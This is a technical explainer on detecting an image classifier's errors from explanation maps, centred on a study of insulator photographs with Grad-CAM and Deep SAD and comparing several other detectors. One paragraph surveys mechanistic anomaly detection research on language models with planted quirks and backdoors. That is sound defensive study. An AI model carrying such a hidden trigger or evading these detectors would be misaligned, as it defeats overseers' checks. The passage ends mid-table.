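| EfficientNet-B0, flashover | 0.001 | 10 | 0.00001 | 32 |
| EfficientNet-B0, broken | 0.0001 | 10 | 0.00001 | 32 |
| MobileNetV3, flashover | 0.001 | 100 | 0.01 | 64 |
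| MobileNetV3, broken | 0.001 | 100 | 0.01 | 64 |

Training could run for up to 1,000 passes through the maps but stopped early after 50 passes without improvement. It took about 5 hours on an NVIDIA T4, a modest data-centre graphics processor. Evaluating a new image took about 0.4 seconds on a laptop processor, or roughly two hours for a collection of 17,104 images. Floreale and colleagues did not systematically optimise these settings, because they wanted to show that the approach was feasible.

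### When all maps collapse to one point

With a learning rate of 0.001, the detector for shells that EfficientNet-B0 classified as broken mapped every explanation to the same point. Every image then had the same anomaly score, so any threshold would have flagged all of them or none. Lowering the learning rate to 0.0001 solved the problem.

Ruff and colleagues had analysed this failure for Deep SVDD, where mapping every input exactly to the centre reduces the distance term to zero. They proved that several design choices make this possible. If training can move the centre, it can set all the network's weights to zero and move the centre to the resulting constant output. Bias terms, which are constants that a layer adds to its output, also make the failure possible. Training can set one layer's weights to zero, so that the layer's output no longer depends on the input, and adjust the later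 layers until the network's output equals the centre. Activation functions with an upper or lower limit other than zero can have the same effect as bias terms, because a unit held at that limit outputs a constant.

Ruff and colleagues therefore fix the centre and use networks without bias terms or bounded activations. The insulator study starts from a pretrained VGG16, which has bias terms, so the study's detectors probably lack part of this protection.

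The Deep SAD paper adds that collapse is not a problem with enough labelled anomalies, since the network must map them away from the centre. This rules out a collapse onto the centre but not onto another point. Suppose that 5% of the maps are errors, η is 10 and the network places every map at the same squared distance s from the centre. The loss is then 0.95s + 0.5/s, which is lowest at s ≈ 0.73. That minimum is about 1.38, far above the 0.22 of the separated example, but it is the lowest loss possible for a network whose output no longer depends on its input.

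The learning rate seems to matter most in practice. Chong and colleagues trained Deep SVDD on photographs, starting from pretrained weights. Training was stable at a rate of 0.0001 for most layers, but the network collapsed at rates ten and a hundred times higher. At the low rate, the network performed about equally well with and without bias terms. The insulator study usually used a rate of 0.001, which is also ten times the starting rate in the original Deep SAD tests.

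Chong and colleagues also tested two additions to the loss. One trains an extra output layer to predict random labels, redrawn at every step, which discourages the embeddings from becoming identical. The other penalizes embeddings that vary too little within a training batch. The random labels usually helped more, but neither addition prevented collapse at the higher learning rates, so a developer who sees identical scores should lower the learning rate first.

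### When training ignores the errors

With η = 10, the anomaly term for the two MobileNetV3 detectors was so small that the known errors had almost no influence on the result. Floreale and colleagues raised η to 100, which made the two terms similar in size and gave satisfactory results.

This failure is easy to produce because the inverse makes the balance between the loss terms depend on the scale of the embedding. If every map starts at a squared distance of 20 from the centre and 5% of the maps are errors, the unlabelled maps contribute 19 to the loss and the errors, with η = 10, only 0.025. In the original Deep SAD tests, performance changed little for values of η between 0.01 and 100, but the insulator maps evidently required a more careful choice.

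Logging the two terms separately during training reveals the problem. In the insulator study's plot for MobileNetV3 and flashover, the terms are similar in size after the correction, and one rises when the other falls. Floreale and colleagues interpret this as the model balancing the two goals.

That check is necessary but not sufficient, because a collapsed detector can pass it. In the collapse example above, each term equals about 0.69 at the lowest point, and any change in s raises one term and lowers the other. To confirm that the detector has learned something, a developer also has to compare the distances of correct and wrong predictions, preferably on maps outside the training set.

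### When there are too few errors

A detector can also appear to train correctly and still give different results each time it is trained. Floreale and colleagues attribute much of the variation between their test folds to the small number of error maps. With so few maps, the random starting weights can strongly affect the trained detector, and a threshold chosen from them is unreliable.

They tested two remedies together on the flashover detector for MobileNetV3. They trained it from three random starts and kept the best version, and they chose the threshold by leave-one-out cross-validation, which sets aside one example at a time and so lets them use more data. The standard deviation of F1 across the five folds fell from 0.19 to 0.10, but the test doesn't show how much each remedy contributed. Both need considerably more computation, and if the validation set contains only a few errors,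 the version they keep may have scored best by chance.

Collecting more errors is the more dependable solution, and a deployed system does this automatically if it stores the operator's corrections. But those corrections come only from flagged images, so retraining on them alone would add more of the errors that the detector already catches. The operator should therefore also check a random sample of unflagged images.

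A few examples of anomalies can be enough to train a detector when the anomalies are easy to see. *An Improved Anomaly Detection Model for Automated Inspection of Power Line Insulators* (2023) describes a detector that learns mostly from pictures of healthy insulator disks and can find early faults after training on very few faulty ones. That detector works on photographs, where damage is visible, but a classifier's error may leave a much weaker trace in an explanation map.

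### Maps from images the classifier has already seen

In their 2023 paper, Floreale and colleagues trained the detector only on maps of validation images, which the classifier had not learned from. The 2025 study used a larger but less suitable set. The classifier trained on 70% of the images, and the other 30% were held out. Each detector trained on the maps of all the classifier's training images in its class, plus 60% of the maps from the held-out images. The remaining held-out images were used to set the threshold and test the result.

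Classifiers usually make far fewer errors on their training images than on new ones, so the additional maps supply many correct predictions and few errors. A rough calculation for EfficientNet-B0 and flashover shows the effect. If the split was even across classes, about 1,800 maps came from training images and 450 from held-out images. About 23% of the classifier's flashover predictions on held-out images were wrong. If the rate on its training images was 1%, the detector had about 18 errors from training images and 105 from held-out ones, or 5.5% of all the maps. (The true numbers may be smaller, since one test fold had only 49 images where an even split would give about 150.)

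In this example, about 84% of the unlabelled maps come from images the classifier has seen, and about 85% of the error maps come from images it has not. The detector could therefore lower its loss by learning to tell familiar images from new ones. In use, every image is new, so a detector that learned this would give high scores to many correct predictions.

This could only happen if the maps of familiar images look different, which is likely for unscaled maps. A classifier tends to give its training images higher class scores, and on a pooling network such as EfficientNet-B0, higher scores go with larger map values. Floreale and colleagues do not report comparing the two groups, but a developer can check whether correct predictions on the held-out images used to train the detector get higher anomaly scores than correct predictions on familiar images. If they clearly do, the developer should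 retrain the detector on held-out maps alone.

Held-out images from the same collection may differ from the images the system later receives. Chapagai and colleagues built an error detector that combined confidence with a measure of how strongly the maps concentrated on the chest. They fitted it on data from the hospital that had supplied the classifier's training images. For the convolutional network, the relation between that measure and correctness reversed at another hospital, which made the transferred detector worse. Deep SAD learns its own features from the maps, but its loss does not prevent such a reversal. A new site needs its own sample of checked predictions, at least for testing the detector and preferably for retraining it.

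### When an ordinary classifier would be simpler

A developer could also train an ordinary classifier to distinguish the maps of correct predictions from those of wrong ones. Training it doesn't require fixing a centre or balancing an inverse distance, and it can output an estimated probability of error. Its main weakness is that it can miss new kinds of error.

The Deep SAD paper compares the two approaches directly. Labelled anomalies came from one class, and the test included eight anomaly classes that neither model was trained on. The table gives the average AUROC.

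| Labelled anomalies in training set | Deep SAD, CIFAR-10 | Classifier, CIFAR-10 | Deep SAD, Fashion-MNIST | Classifier, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.726 | 0.556 | 0.900 | 0.744 |
| 5% | 0.779 | 0.635 | 0.905 | 0.768 |
| 10% | 0.798 | 0.677 | 0.913 | 0.790 |
| 20% | 0.819 | 0.805 | 0.910 | 0.814 |

The classifier is much worse with few labelled anomalies, but it nearly catches up on CIFAR-10 at 20%, or about 1,250 labelled anomalies beside 5,000 normal images. In a separate test, the researchers kept the share at 5% but drew the labelled anomalies from more classes. The classifier caught up on Fashion-MNIST and on a collection of handwritten digits, but not on CIFAR-10.

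These tests are harder on the classifier than screening maps might be. Misclassifications within one predicted class all come from the same network, and causes such as glare or a particular kind of stain can recur. Errors on new images are also more common than anomaly detection usually assumes. They made up 13% to 23% of the fault predictions in the insulator study, depending on the classifier and the class, and about half or more of the positive predictions in the chest study.

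An ordinary classifier is therefore the simpler choice when a developer has at least several hundred errors per class, collected from the kind of images the system will process in use. If the developer has only a few dozen errors, or expects new cameras and sites, Deep SAD is probably the better choice. Floreale and colleagues compared Deep SAD with an existing check on maps but not with an ordinary classifier, so we don't yet know which would do better on insulator maps.

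## Choosing a different representation or detector

The insulator system records each decision as a Grad-CAM map and scores the map with Deep SAD. A developer can replace either part. Similar detectors use relevance scores for internal features, raw gradients or a network's activations, and score these with methods ranging from a plain average to a trained classifier. Most tests of these detectors covered tasks other than finding an image classifier's mistakes on ordinary images, so their results can't be compared directly with those for insulators.

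### Relevance per feature instead of per position

Grad-CAM adds up the feature maps to get one number per position, but a detector can instead add up the positions to get one number per feature map. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) does this with Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX). PCX treats each feature map as a concept, such as a feather texture or the colour red, and calculates how much it contributed to the predicted class (its relevance).

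The calculation is short for the last layer of a network that ends in average pooling and one linear layer. Multiplying every value of feature map k by its gradient and adding up the products gives

rₖ = wₖ × (1/HW) Σ Aₖ(u, v)

The earlier Grad-CAM example had three feature maps with averages of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 and weights of 1, 0.5 and −1. Their relevances are 1, 0.25 and −0.5, which add up to 0.75, the class score minus the bias. Unlike the Grad-CAM map, the relevances keep the third feature map's evidence against the class, but they don't show where in the image the evidence is. A detector using them could therefore distinguish an ID tag from flashover damage only if the two activate different features.

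Dreyer and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for most of their results. LRP passes the class score back through the network one layer at a time, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed into it in proportion to their contributions.

PCX then models the usual relevances of each class. Deep SAD has a single centre, but a class can have several usual patterns. A network may use different features for flamingos photographed up close than for flamingos standing in water. PCX therefore fits a Gaussian mixture to the relevance vectors of the class's training images:

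p(r) = Σⱼ λⱼ N(r; μⱼ, Cⱼ)

Each Gaussian N has a mean μⱼ, which Dreyer and colleagues call a prototype, and a covariance matrix Cⱼ, which records how much the relevances vary and which of them rise and fall together. The weights λⱼ are not negative and add up to 1. For n features, the density of one Gaussian is

N(r; μ, C) = (2π)^(−n/2) × det(C)^(−1/2) × exp(−½ (r − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (r − μ))

The log-likelihood log p(r) is low for an unusual prediction, so −log p(r) can serve as the anomaly score. The difference vector Δ = r − μ, where μ is the nearest prototype, then shows why the prediction is unusual. Positive entries mark features the network used more than usual, and negative entries mark features it used less.

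For example, suppose the flamingo prototype has a relevance of 0.6 for redness and 0.2 for water, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3, and the two vary independently. A new image has relevances of 0.3 and 0.5, so Δ = (−0.3, 0.3). The two differences are equally large, but redness is three standard deviations below its mean, while water is only one above. The log-likelihood is (9 + 1)/2 = 5 lower than at the prototype, and redness accounts for 4.5 of that.

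### How well PCX finds outliers

Dreyer and colleagues tested the score on groups of eight related animal classes from ImageNet, such as eight kinds of cat. They fitted the mixture to one class and measured how well the log-likelihood separated that class from the others. The table gives the AUC (the same measure as AUROC), averaged over several layers.

| What the mixture was fitted to | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
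|---|---|---|---|
| LRP relevances | 0.709 | 0.788 | 0.828 |
| Activation times gradient | 0.704 | 0.783 | 0.729 |
| Average activations | 0.558 | 0.608 | 0.602 |

Activations show which features are present in the image, whereas relevances show which of them the network used to classify it. The gap between them is a good reason to build a detector on explanations. But the outliers in this test were images from neighbouring classes, and the network may have classified most of them correctly. A misclassified lynx is harder to detect, because the network has found enough evidence for "tiger cat" to predict that class.

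A second test used images from unrelated collections, such as textures and indoor scenes. On networks trained to recognise bird species, PCX reached an average AUC of 0.980, compared with 0.920 for the highest class probability. On networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a measure computed from all the class scores did slightly better than PCX.

PCX missed, for example, a blurred picture that VGG-16 classified as a Windsor tie. Many training pictures of ties have low resolution, so the network had learned to use blur as evidence for the class, and the relevances looked normal. Deep SAD has the same weakness when a shortcut is common among correct predictions. With PCX, though, a developer can see that blur was the most relevant feature.

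The number of prototypes also affects what counts as unusual. In the ImageNet class "carton", Dreyer and colleagues found a cluster of outliers showing cats in cartons, for which the network used cat features as evidence for "carton". When they increased the number of prototypes, these images got their own prototype, so new pictures of cats in cartons would pass as normal. More prototypes improved outlier detection in the animal test, but the prototypes became less stable when refitted on different subsets of the data.

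PCX needs no labelled errors, but it needs enough images to estimate the covariances, which Dreyer and colleagues name as a limitation. The insulator collection contains 1,204 broken shells, fewer than the 1,280 feature maps in the last layer of EfficientNet-B0. A full covariance matrix estimated from fewer images than features has no inverse, so the formula above would fail without a correction such as adding a small constant to the diagonal. A simpler option is the Euclidean distance to the nearest prototype of the predicted class, which uses no covariances. It did almost as well on the bird networks, with an average AUC of 0.971.

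### Attention maps of a steering network

In *ThirdEye*, Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) applied anomaly detection to the explanation maps of DAVE-2, a network that steers a simulated car. DAVE-2 takes a camera image and outputs a steering angle between −25° and +25°, not a class. ThirdEye is therefore designed to predict a failure of the whole system, in which the car leaves the road one to three seconds later.

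The maps come from SmoothGrad, which computes the gradient of the output with respect to every pixel and averages it over 20 noisy copies of the image. ThirdEye can reduce a map to a single score in three ways:

- the average of all its values
- the average change from the previous frame's map
- the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on maps from normal driving

The autoencoder compresses each saliency map to two numbers and reconstructs unfamiliar maps poorly. It is the closest of the three to Deep SAD but uses no examples of failure. ThirdEye takes the highest score within a short window of frames and raises an alarm if that score exceeds a threshold set using data from normal driving.

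The average discards position, and the change score may do so too. The published formula averages the signed differences between two maps, which equals the difference between their averages. If the highlighted region moves to the opposite corner, as from [[1, 0], [0, 0]] to [[0, 0], [0, 1]], the score is zero. If the code follows this formula, the score measures only how quickly the overall strength of the gradients changes.

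Stocco and colleagues tested the scores on 349 failures. About a third came from driving in rain, snow, fog or darkness, conditions absent from the network's training data. The rest came from driving in ordinary sunshine with networks the researchers had deliberately damaged, for example by training them on wrong labels. The comparison method, SelfOracle, applies an autoencoder to the camera images and does not use the driving network. Stocco and colleagues report F3, the F-score with β = 3, which weights recall more heavily than precision.

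| Detector | Precision | Recall | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the map | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Change from the previous map | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Autoencoder on maps | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| SelfOracle (autoencoder on images) | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

The damaged networks resemble ordinary misclassification more closely, since their input images are normal. On these networks, the change score caught every failure, while SelfOracle caught 74%. An earlier study, *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), trained a second network to predict the size of a steering network's error, and its predictions were also better from saliency maps than from camera images.

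However, ThirdEye's result on damaged networks relies on a threshold that Stocco and colleagues set using maps from the undamaged network. A damaged network may produce different maps even when it is driving well, so some alarms may reflect the change of network rather than an approaching failure.

### The comparison with uncertainty estimates

A later study, *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024), gave much less favourable results for ThirdEye. It compared ThirdEye with two ways of estimating a steering network's uncertainty. A deep ensemble trains several copies of the network from different random starts and uses the variance of their steering angles as the uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network repeatedly, switching off a random selection of units each time, and uses the variance between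 runs.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye, change from the previous map | 0.24 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| SelfOracle | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

ThirdEye's recall remained high, but about three in four of its alarms were false. It was also 105 times slower than the ensembles, because it has to compute a SmoothGrad map for every frame. An ensemble of five took 2.5 milliseconds per image.

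Grewal and colleagues reused the simulations from the 2022 study but evaluated the methods differently. Stocco and colleagues had used 15-frame windows throughout, although the recordings came from computers running at different frame rates. Grewal and colleagues matched the windows to the true frame rate and counted 265 failures. They also chose the best threshold setting for each method, which made SelfOracle's threshold stricter than before. In extreme weather, ThirdEye's F3 fell from 0.80 to 0.66 and SelfOracle's rose from 0.33 to 0.92, reversing their order. The change is so large that neither study's ranking of those two methods is reliable. The ensembles' lead over ThirdEye is more convincing because it appeared in all three groups of failures.

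An image classifier provides its confidence with almost no extra computation, whereas a steering network like DAVE-2 outputs no probability, so estimating its uncertainty requires extra networks or runs. A developer with enough compute for SmoothGrad maps can probably also run a small ensemble, and should include one when comparing detectors.

### Counting abnormal gradients

Chen and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, leave out the map altogether and look for abnormal patterns in the gradients that Grad-CAM would average. They observed that many of these gradients are exactly zero when a network classifies a familiar kind of image, and that far fewer are zero for an unfamiliar kind. Their GAIA-Z score therefore uses the share of non-zero gradients in each feature map:

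zₖ = (number of positions where ∂y/∂Aₖ(u, v) ≠ 0) / HW

The score is the square root of the sum of zₖ² over all the feature maps in the chosen layers. For two feature maps with gradients [[0, 0], [0.3, 0]] and [[0.1, 0.2], [0.3, 0]], the shares zₖ are 0.25 and 0.75, and the score is √(0.0625 + 0.5625) ≈ 0.79.

If a network ends in average pooling and one linear layer, the gradients just before the pooling step are wₖ/HW for every image with the same predicted class. Counting them would give the same result for all of those images, so the method has to use gradients from earlier layers.

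A second score, GAIA-A, uses the size of each feature map's average gradient, the same kind of average that Grad-CAM uses as weights. It combines all the classes, not just the predicted one, and divides the inner layers' averages by the square root of an average from the last layer. Neither score requires training or labelled errors, but a user still needs some normal images to choose a threshold.

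The table gives the average AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar images. ASH is a competing method that removes or simplifies part of the network's activations.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.895 | 0.743 | 0.793 |
| ASH | 0.944 | 0.772 | 0.934 |
| GAIA-Z | 0.993 | 0.949 | 0.869 |
| GAIA-A | 0.975 | 0.864 | 0.919 |

Chen and colleagues note that ASH, which did best on ImageNet, needs careful tuning, unlike their own scores. They also report that GAIA performs poorly on vision transformers.

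These figures don't show how well GAIA would find misclassifications. The unfamiliar images came from other collections and showed things outside the network's classes, such as house numbers or textures given to a network whose ten classes are all animals or vehicles. Every prediction on such an image is wrong. The images also differ from the training images in style, resolution and content, and a detector can use any of these differences.

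A misclassified insulator shell, by contrast, comes from the same cameras as the correctly classified ones and belongs to one of the three classes. It may differ from them only by a stain. The benchmark even penalizes a detector for giving such images high scores, because it treats every image from the familiar collection as normal, including those that the network misclassified.

The benchmark becomes harder when the two image collections look alike. For a different network trained on CIFAR-100, GAIA-Z separated house numbers from CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 0.972. On TinyImageNet, whose small photographs of everyday things resemble those in CIFAR-100, it reached only 0.734, below the 0.778 obtained by using the highest class probability. GAIA would therefore be most useful for catching pictures that should never have reached the classifier, such as a drone image with no insulator.

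### A supervised detector on internal features

Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"*, built a detector from the activations inside a network that segments tumours in medical scans, labelling each pixel as tumour or not tumour. They count a segmentation as a failure if its Dice score is at or below a chosen limit. The Dice score is twice the area shared by the predicted and true tumour regions, divided by the sum of the two regions' areas. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

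Raw activations are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder converts them into a longer list in which only a few entries are active at once. From the activations h it computes

z = ReLU(W h + b)

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and a second linear layer then rebuilds h from z. Training in its standard form minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ĥ is the rebuilt version. The first term preserves the information in h, and the second pushes the entries of z towards zero. Ma and colleagues used a variant that directly limits the number of active entries to about 8 out of 1,536.

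They trained one such autoencoder for each of six layers and joined the results into a list of 9,216 numbers. They then used labelled examples to train XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, to distinguish failures from successes. This detector is an ordinary classifier, so it needs enough labelled failures.

Failures had fewer and weaker active entries than successes. In one failed case, an entry that usually responds to tumours was almost inactive, although entries for the surrounding anatomy were active as usual. To check that this tumour entry affects the output, the researchers doubled its value inside the network. The Dice score fell by 0.173, whereas doubling an unrelated entry raised it by 0.035.

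On prostate scans from the hospitals that supplied the training data, the detector reached an F1 of 0.635. Test-time augmentation, which runs the network on six altered versions of each image and measures how much the outlines differ, reached 0.592. The gain is modest, but the detector runs the segmentation network only once per image. Its full pipeline increased the time per image by about 40%, from 126 to 176 milliseconds.

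Ma and colleagues then used the two detectors to remove probable false alarms from the outlines. This lowered the average Dice score from 0.513 to 0.434 with test-time augmentation and to 0.501 with the new detector. The drop with both detectors is a reason to send flagged images to a person rather than correct them automatically.

The result on a second prostate collection is more encouraging. Without retraining, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.736, while four scores based on the network's output stayed between 0.48 and 0.53. This comparison may overstate the detector's advantage, though, because one of the output scores had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as would happen if it had the same value for nearly every image. A better measure of the network's confidence might have performed better.

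The choice of layers had a large effect. Entries from all six layers gave an F1 of 0.635, compared with 0.576 for the deepest layers alone and 0.445 for the earliest layers alone. Grad-CAM normally uses a single late layer, so a detector built on its maps may miss useful information from earlier layers. Replacing XGBoost with logistic regression reduced F1 to 0.592, which suggests that a linear model can capture much of the signal.

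The method has two practical drawbacks. Ma and colleagues had to train separate autoencoders for each type of cancer. They also took some of the labelled examples from the segmentation network's own training images, a weakness shared with the insulator study.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to detect when a model produces an output for unusual internal reasons. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center proposed it in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. His example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show. The model normally predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be in the vault, but it could predict the same picture because a thief will leave a replica. A detector should flag the second case even though the output looks normal. EleutherAI tested simple versions on language models that it had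 trained to answer correctly when a prompt contained certain names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained others. In EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, the best detector that learned only from trusted examples measured how far a model's activations lay from their usual range. Its average AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.85 for the best detectors based on attribution. Dreyer and colleagues found the opposite order for images. The same kind of activation detector identified images altered to fool a standard image classifier with an AUROC of about 0.8, but it did no better than chance on a classifier trained to resist such changes. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, concluded that no detector worked across all models and tasks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports more consistent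 results, with AUROCs of at least 0.98 for several kinds of backdoor in language models. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger in the input. The method estimates how strongly each new input and trusted data influence each other through the model's weights. An ordinary misclassification may be harder to find than a backdoor, because the network can make the mistake through the same internal steps that usually give the right answer.

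### What each choice needs and provides

None of these studies compares its method with Deep SAD on explanation maps, so their results don't show which method would find the most misclassifications. For a model like the insulator classifier, PCX is probably the easiest alternative to try. It works with the existing network and needs no labelled errors for fitting, so a developer can keep all the known errors for testing. With several hundred labelled errors, a supervised detector on internal features is also reasonable.

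| Choice | What it needs | What it provides | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM maps with Deep SAD | Correct predictions and some known errors for each class | A map for the reviewer and a score that makes use of known errors | Misclassified insulator shells |
| PCX | Enough images per class to fit a mixture | Several usual patterns per class and a list of over-used and under-used features | Images from neighbouring classes and other collections |
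| ThirdEye | Maps from normal operation and time to compute one per frame | A score that needs no examples of failure | A simulated car leaving the road |
| Deep ensemble | Several trained copies of the network | The best results in the driving comparison, but no explanation | A simulated car leaving the road |
| GAIA | Access to gradients, preferably in a convolutional network | A score that needs no training | Images from outside the training classes |
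| Sparse-autoencoder features with XGBoost | Many labelled failures and an autoencoder for each layer used | Features that a person can partly interpret, and some success on a new collection | Failed tumour outlines |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection | Trusted examples and access to the network's internals | A chance of catching unusual causes behind normal-looking outputs | Mainly language models with planted behaviours |

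## Setting the threshold and counting the review work

The threshold on the anomaly score determines how many images the operator reviews and how many errors they can correct. The insulator system sets its threshold by maximising an F-beta score on labelled validation images.

### The F-beta score in counts

The effect of β is easiest to see with counts in place of precision and recall. If TP is the number of flagged errors, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed errors, then

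Fβ = (1 + β²) TP / ((1 + β²) TP + β² FN + FP)

Each false alarm adds 1 to the denominator of the Fβ score, and each missed error adds β². With β = 1, the two count equally. With β = 0.1, a missed error adds 0.01, so for a given number of flagged errors, one false alarm lowers the score as much as a hundred missed errors.

Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, trace the score to a 1979 book on information retrieval by van Rijsbergen. There, β is the importance the user gives to recall relative to precision. Floreale and colleagues set β to 0.1 to keep the operator's workload small.

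### Three thresholds on one test fold

Floreale and colleagues report counts for one test fold of 49 shells that EfficientNet-B0 classified as flashover. The classifier was right about 33 of them and wrong about 16, an accuracy of 67%. Wrong predictions accounted for 20% of the 35 maps less than 0.4 from the centre, 50% of those between 0.4 and 1.1, and all of those farther away.

They then used the validation images to choose a threshold for each of three values of β. The table shows the results of applying each threshold to the 49 test images, assuming the operator corrects every flagged error.

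| β | Threshold | Errors flagged | False alarms | Precision | Recall | Share reviewed | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 6% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 10% | 76% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 41% | 88% |

For the first row, F0.1 is 1.01 × 3 / (1.01 × 3 + 0.01 × 13 + 0) = 0.96. The next table gives all the scores, with a last row for an operator who reviews every image.

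| Threshold | F0.1 | F0.5 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 1.1 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Review everything | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

On the new images, each score is highest at the threshold chosen for it on the validation images, so the choice carried over well here. But the counts are tiny, and three correct flags out of three are compatible with a true precision as low as about 29%, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval.

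Lowering the threshold from 1.1 to 0.2 adds 15 images to the review, of which 6 (40%) are misclassified. Picking at random from the 44 images not yet flagged would give 27%, so the anomaly score is better than chance in this range, but not by much.

### Why a small β flags so few images

Chzhen (2019), in *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification*, proved what the best rule looks like when the probability of error is known for each image. The rule flags every image whose probability of error is above

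best achievable Fβ / (1 + β²)

For β = 1, this cut-off is half the best F1, as Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy had also derived in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014). The cut-off for F1 therefore never exceeds 50%, while the cut-off for F0.1 can reach 99%.

Deep SAD outputs distances, not probabilities, but the rule still fits the fold. The best scores in the table give cut-offs of 0.96/1.01 = 95% for β = 0.1, 0.56/1.25 = 44% for β = 0.5 and 0.56/2 = 28% for β = 1. Two images lie between the thresholds of 1.9 and 1.1, and one of them is misclassified. That 50% error rate is high enough for β = 0.5 but far too low for β = 0.1. The next 15 images have an error rate of 40%, so they are worth flagging only for β = 1.

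A cut-off of 95% is hard to justify by cost. Suppose that reviewing an image costs c, an uncorrected error costs L, and the reviewer is always right. Reviewing is then worthwhile when the probability of error is above c/L, so a 95% cut-off makes sense only if a review costs 95% as much as an error. Having an operator look at a photograph presumably costs much less than sending a crew to a healthy insulator. If an error costs ten times as much as a review, the cut-off should be 10%. In the fold, even the group of maps closest to the centre had an error rate of 20%, so at that cut-off the operator should review all 49 images.

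Lipton and colleagues also point out that a cut-off based on costs depends only on the costs, while one based on F1 also depends on the other images in the batch, so the same image can pass in one batch and not in another. A developer who knows roughly what reviews and errors cost should use those figures directly. One with a fixed number of reviewer hours can rank the images and review as many as time allows.

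#### One image can decide the threshold

With β = 0.1, a small validation set also makes the threshold unstable. If the set contains 16 errors, flagging one of them with no false alarms gives an F0.1 of 0.871, which is higher than the 0.866 from flagging seven with one false alarm. The best threshold will therefore usually lie just above the anomaly score of the most unusual map from a correct prediction, so the number of errors the detector can catch depends on that one map.

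If, however, the most unusual map belongs to a correct prediction, for example because of glare, every threshold produces at least one false alarm. Flagging one error with one false alarm scores 0.47, and flagging ten errors with ten false alarms scores 0.50. A setting meant to keep the workload small may therefore lower the threshold until the operator has to review a large part of the images.

In the extreme case where the score carries no information about errors, Lipton and colleagues proved that flagging everything maximises the expected F1. The same calculation works for Fβ with any β above zero, because each additional flag raises recall while the expected precision stays equal to the error rate.

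### From flagged images to accuracy

If the reviewer is always right, each flagged error becomes a correct label and nothing else changes. The accuracy on N images therefore rises by TP/N. This number can be written in two ways:

accuracy gain = share reviewed × precision = error rate × recall

The first product is ((TP + FP)/N) × (TP/(TP + FP)) and the second is ((TP + FN)/N) × (TP/(TP + FN)). Both reduce to TP/N. At the threshold of 0.2 in the fold, 20/49 × 10/20 and 16/49 × 10/16 both equal 10/49, a gain of 20 percentage points.

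The gain therefore can't exceed the error rate or the share of images reviewed, however good the detector is. The number of reviews per corrected error is 1/precision, or two at a precision of 50%.

Real reviewers make mistakes. If they correct a share a of the errors they see and spoil a share b of the correct labels, the gain becomes

share reviewed × (precision × a − (1 − precision) × b)

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the gain at the threshold of 0.2 falls from 20 to 16 points. If reviewers are perfect, false alarms only waste their time. Otherwise, each false alarm could also lead a reviewer to change a correct label to a wrong one.

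### How the insulator study was set up

The photographs come from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit research organisation. EPRI's *Insulator Defect Image Dataset* (2020) lists 1,596 training photographs showing 1,788 strings of insulators, with a box drawn around each labelled shell. Floreale and colleagues used a later release with more labelled shells, which belonged to a competition. Entrants had to locate the shells as well as classify them, according to IEEE DataPort's *Insulator Defect Detection* page. Floreale and colleagues did not have to locate the shells because they cut them out using the supplied boxes. A system in service would need another model to find the shells, and any boxes that model placed badly could cause further misclassifications.

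Shells on the same insulator string share lighting, background and camera angle, so a random split would put near-copies in both the training and the test set. Floreale and colleagues therefore kept all images of an insulator together when they separated the held-out images from the classifiers' training images. They do not report doing the same for the later division into folds, so the detector may have trained on some shells from the same strings as its test shells.

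Both classifiers were right about 91% of the held-out images. Most of these show healthy shells, and the predictions of damage were less reliable:

| Classifier and predicted class | Correct | Wrong (error rate) |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0, flashover | 76.6% | 23.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0, broken | 86.6% | 13.4% |
| MobileNetV3, flashover | 83.9% | 16.1% |
| MobileNetV3, broken | 82.4% | 17.6% |

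The researchers ran five-fold cross-validation for each of the four combinations, repeating the experiment five times with different test images. In each fold, they used 20% of the held-out images in the class to set the threshold, with β = 0.1, and another 20% for testing.

### The main results

The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the five folds.

| Classifier and predicted class | Accuracy gain (points) | Share reviewed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
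|---|---|---|---|---|---|
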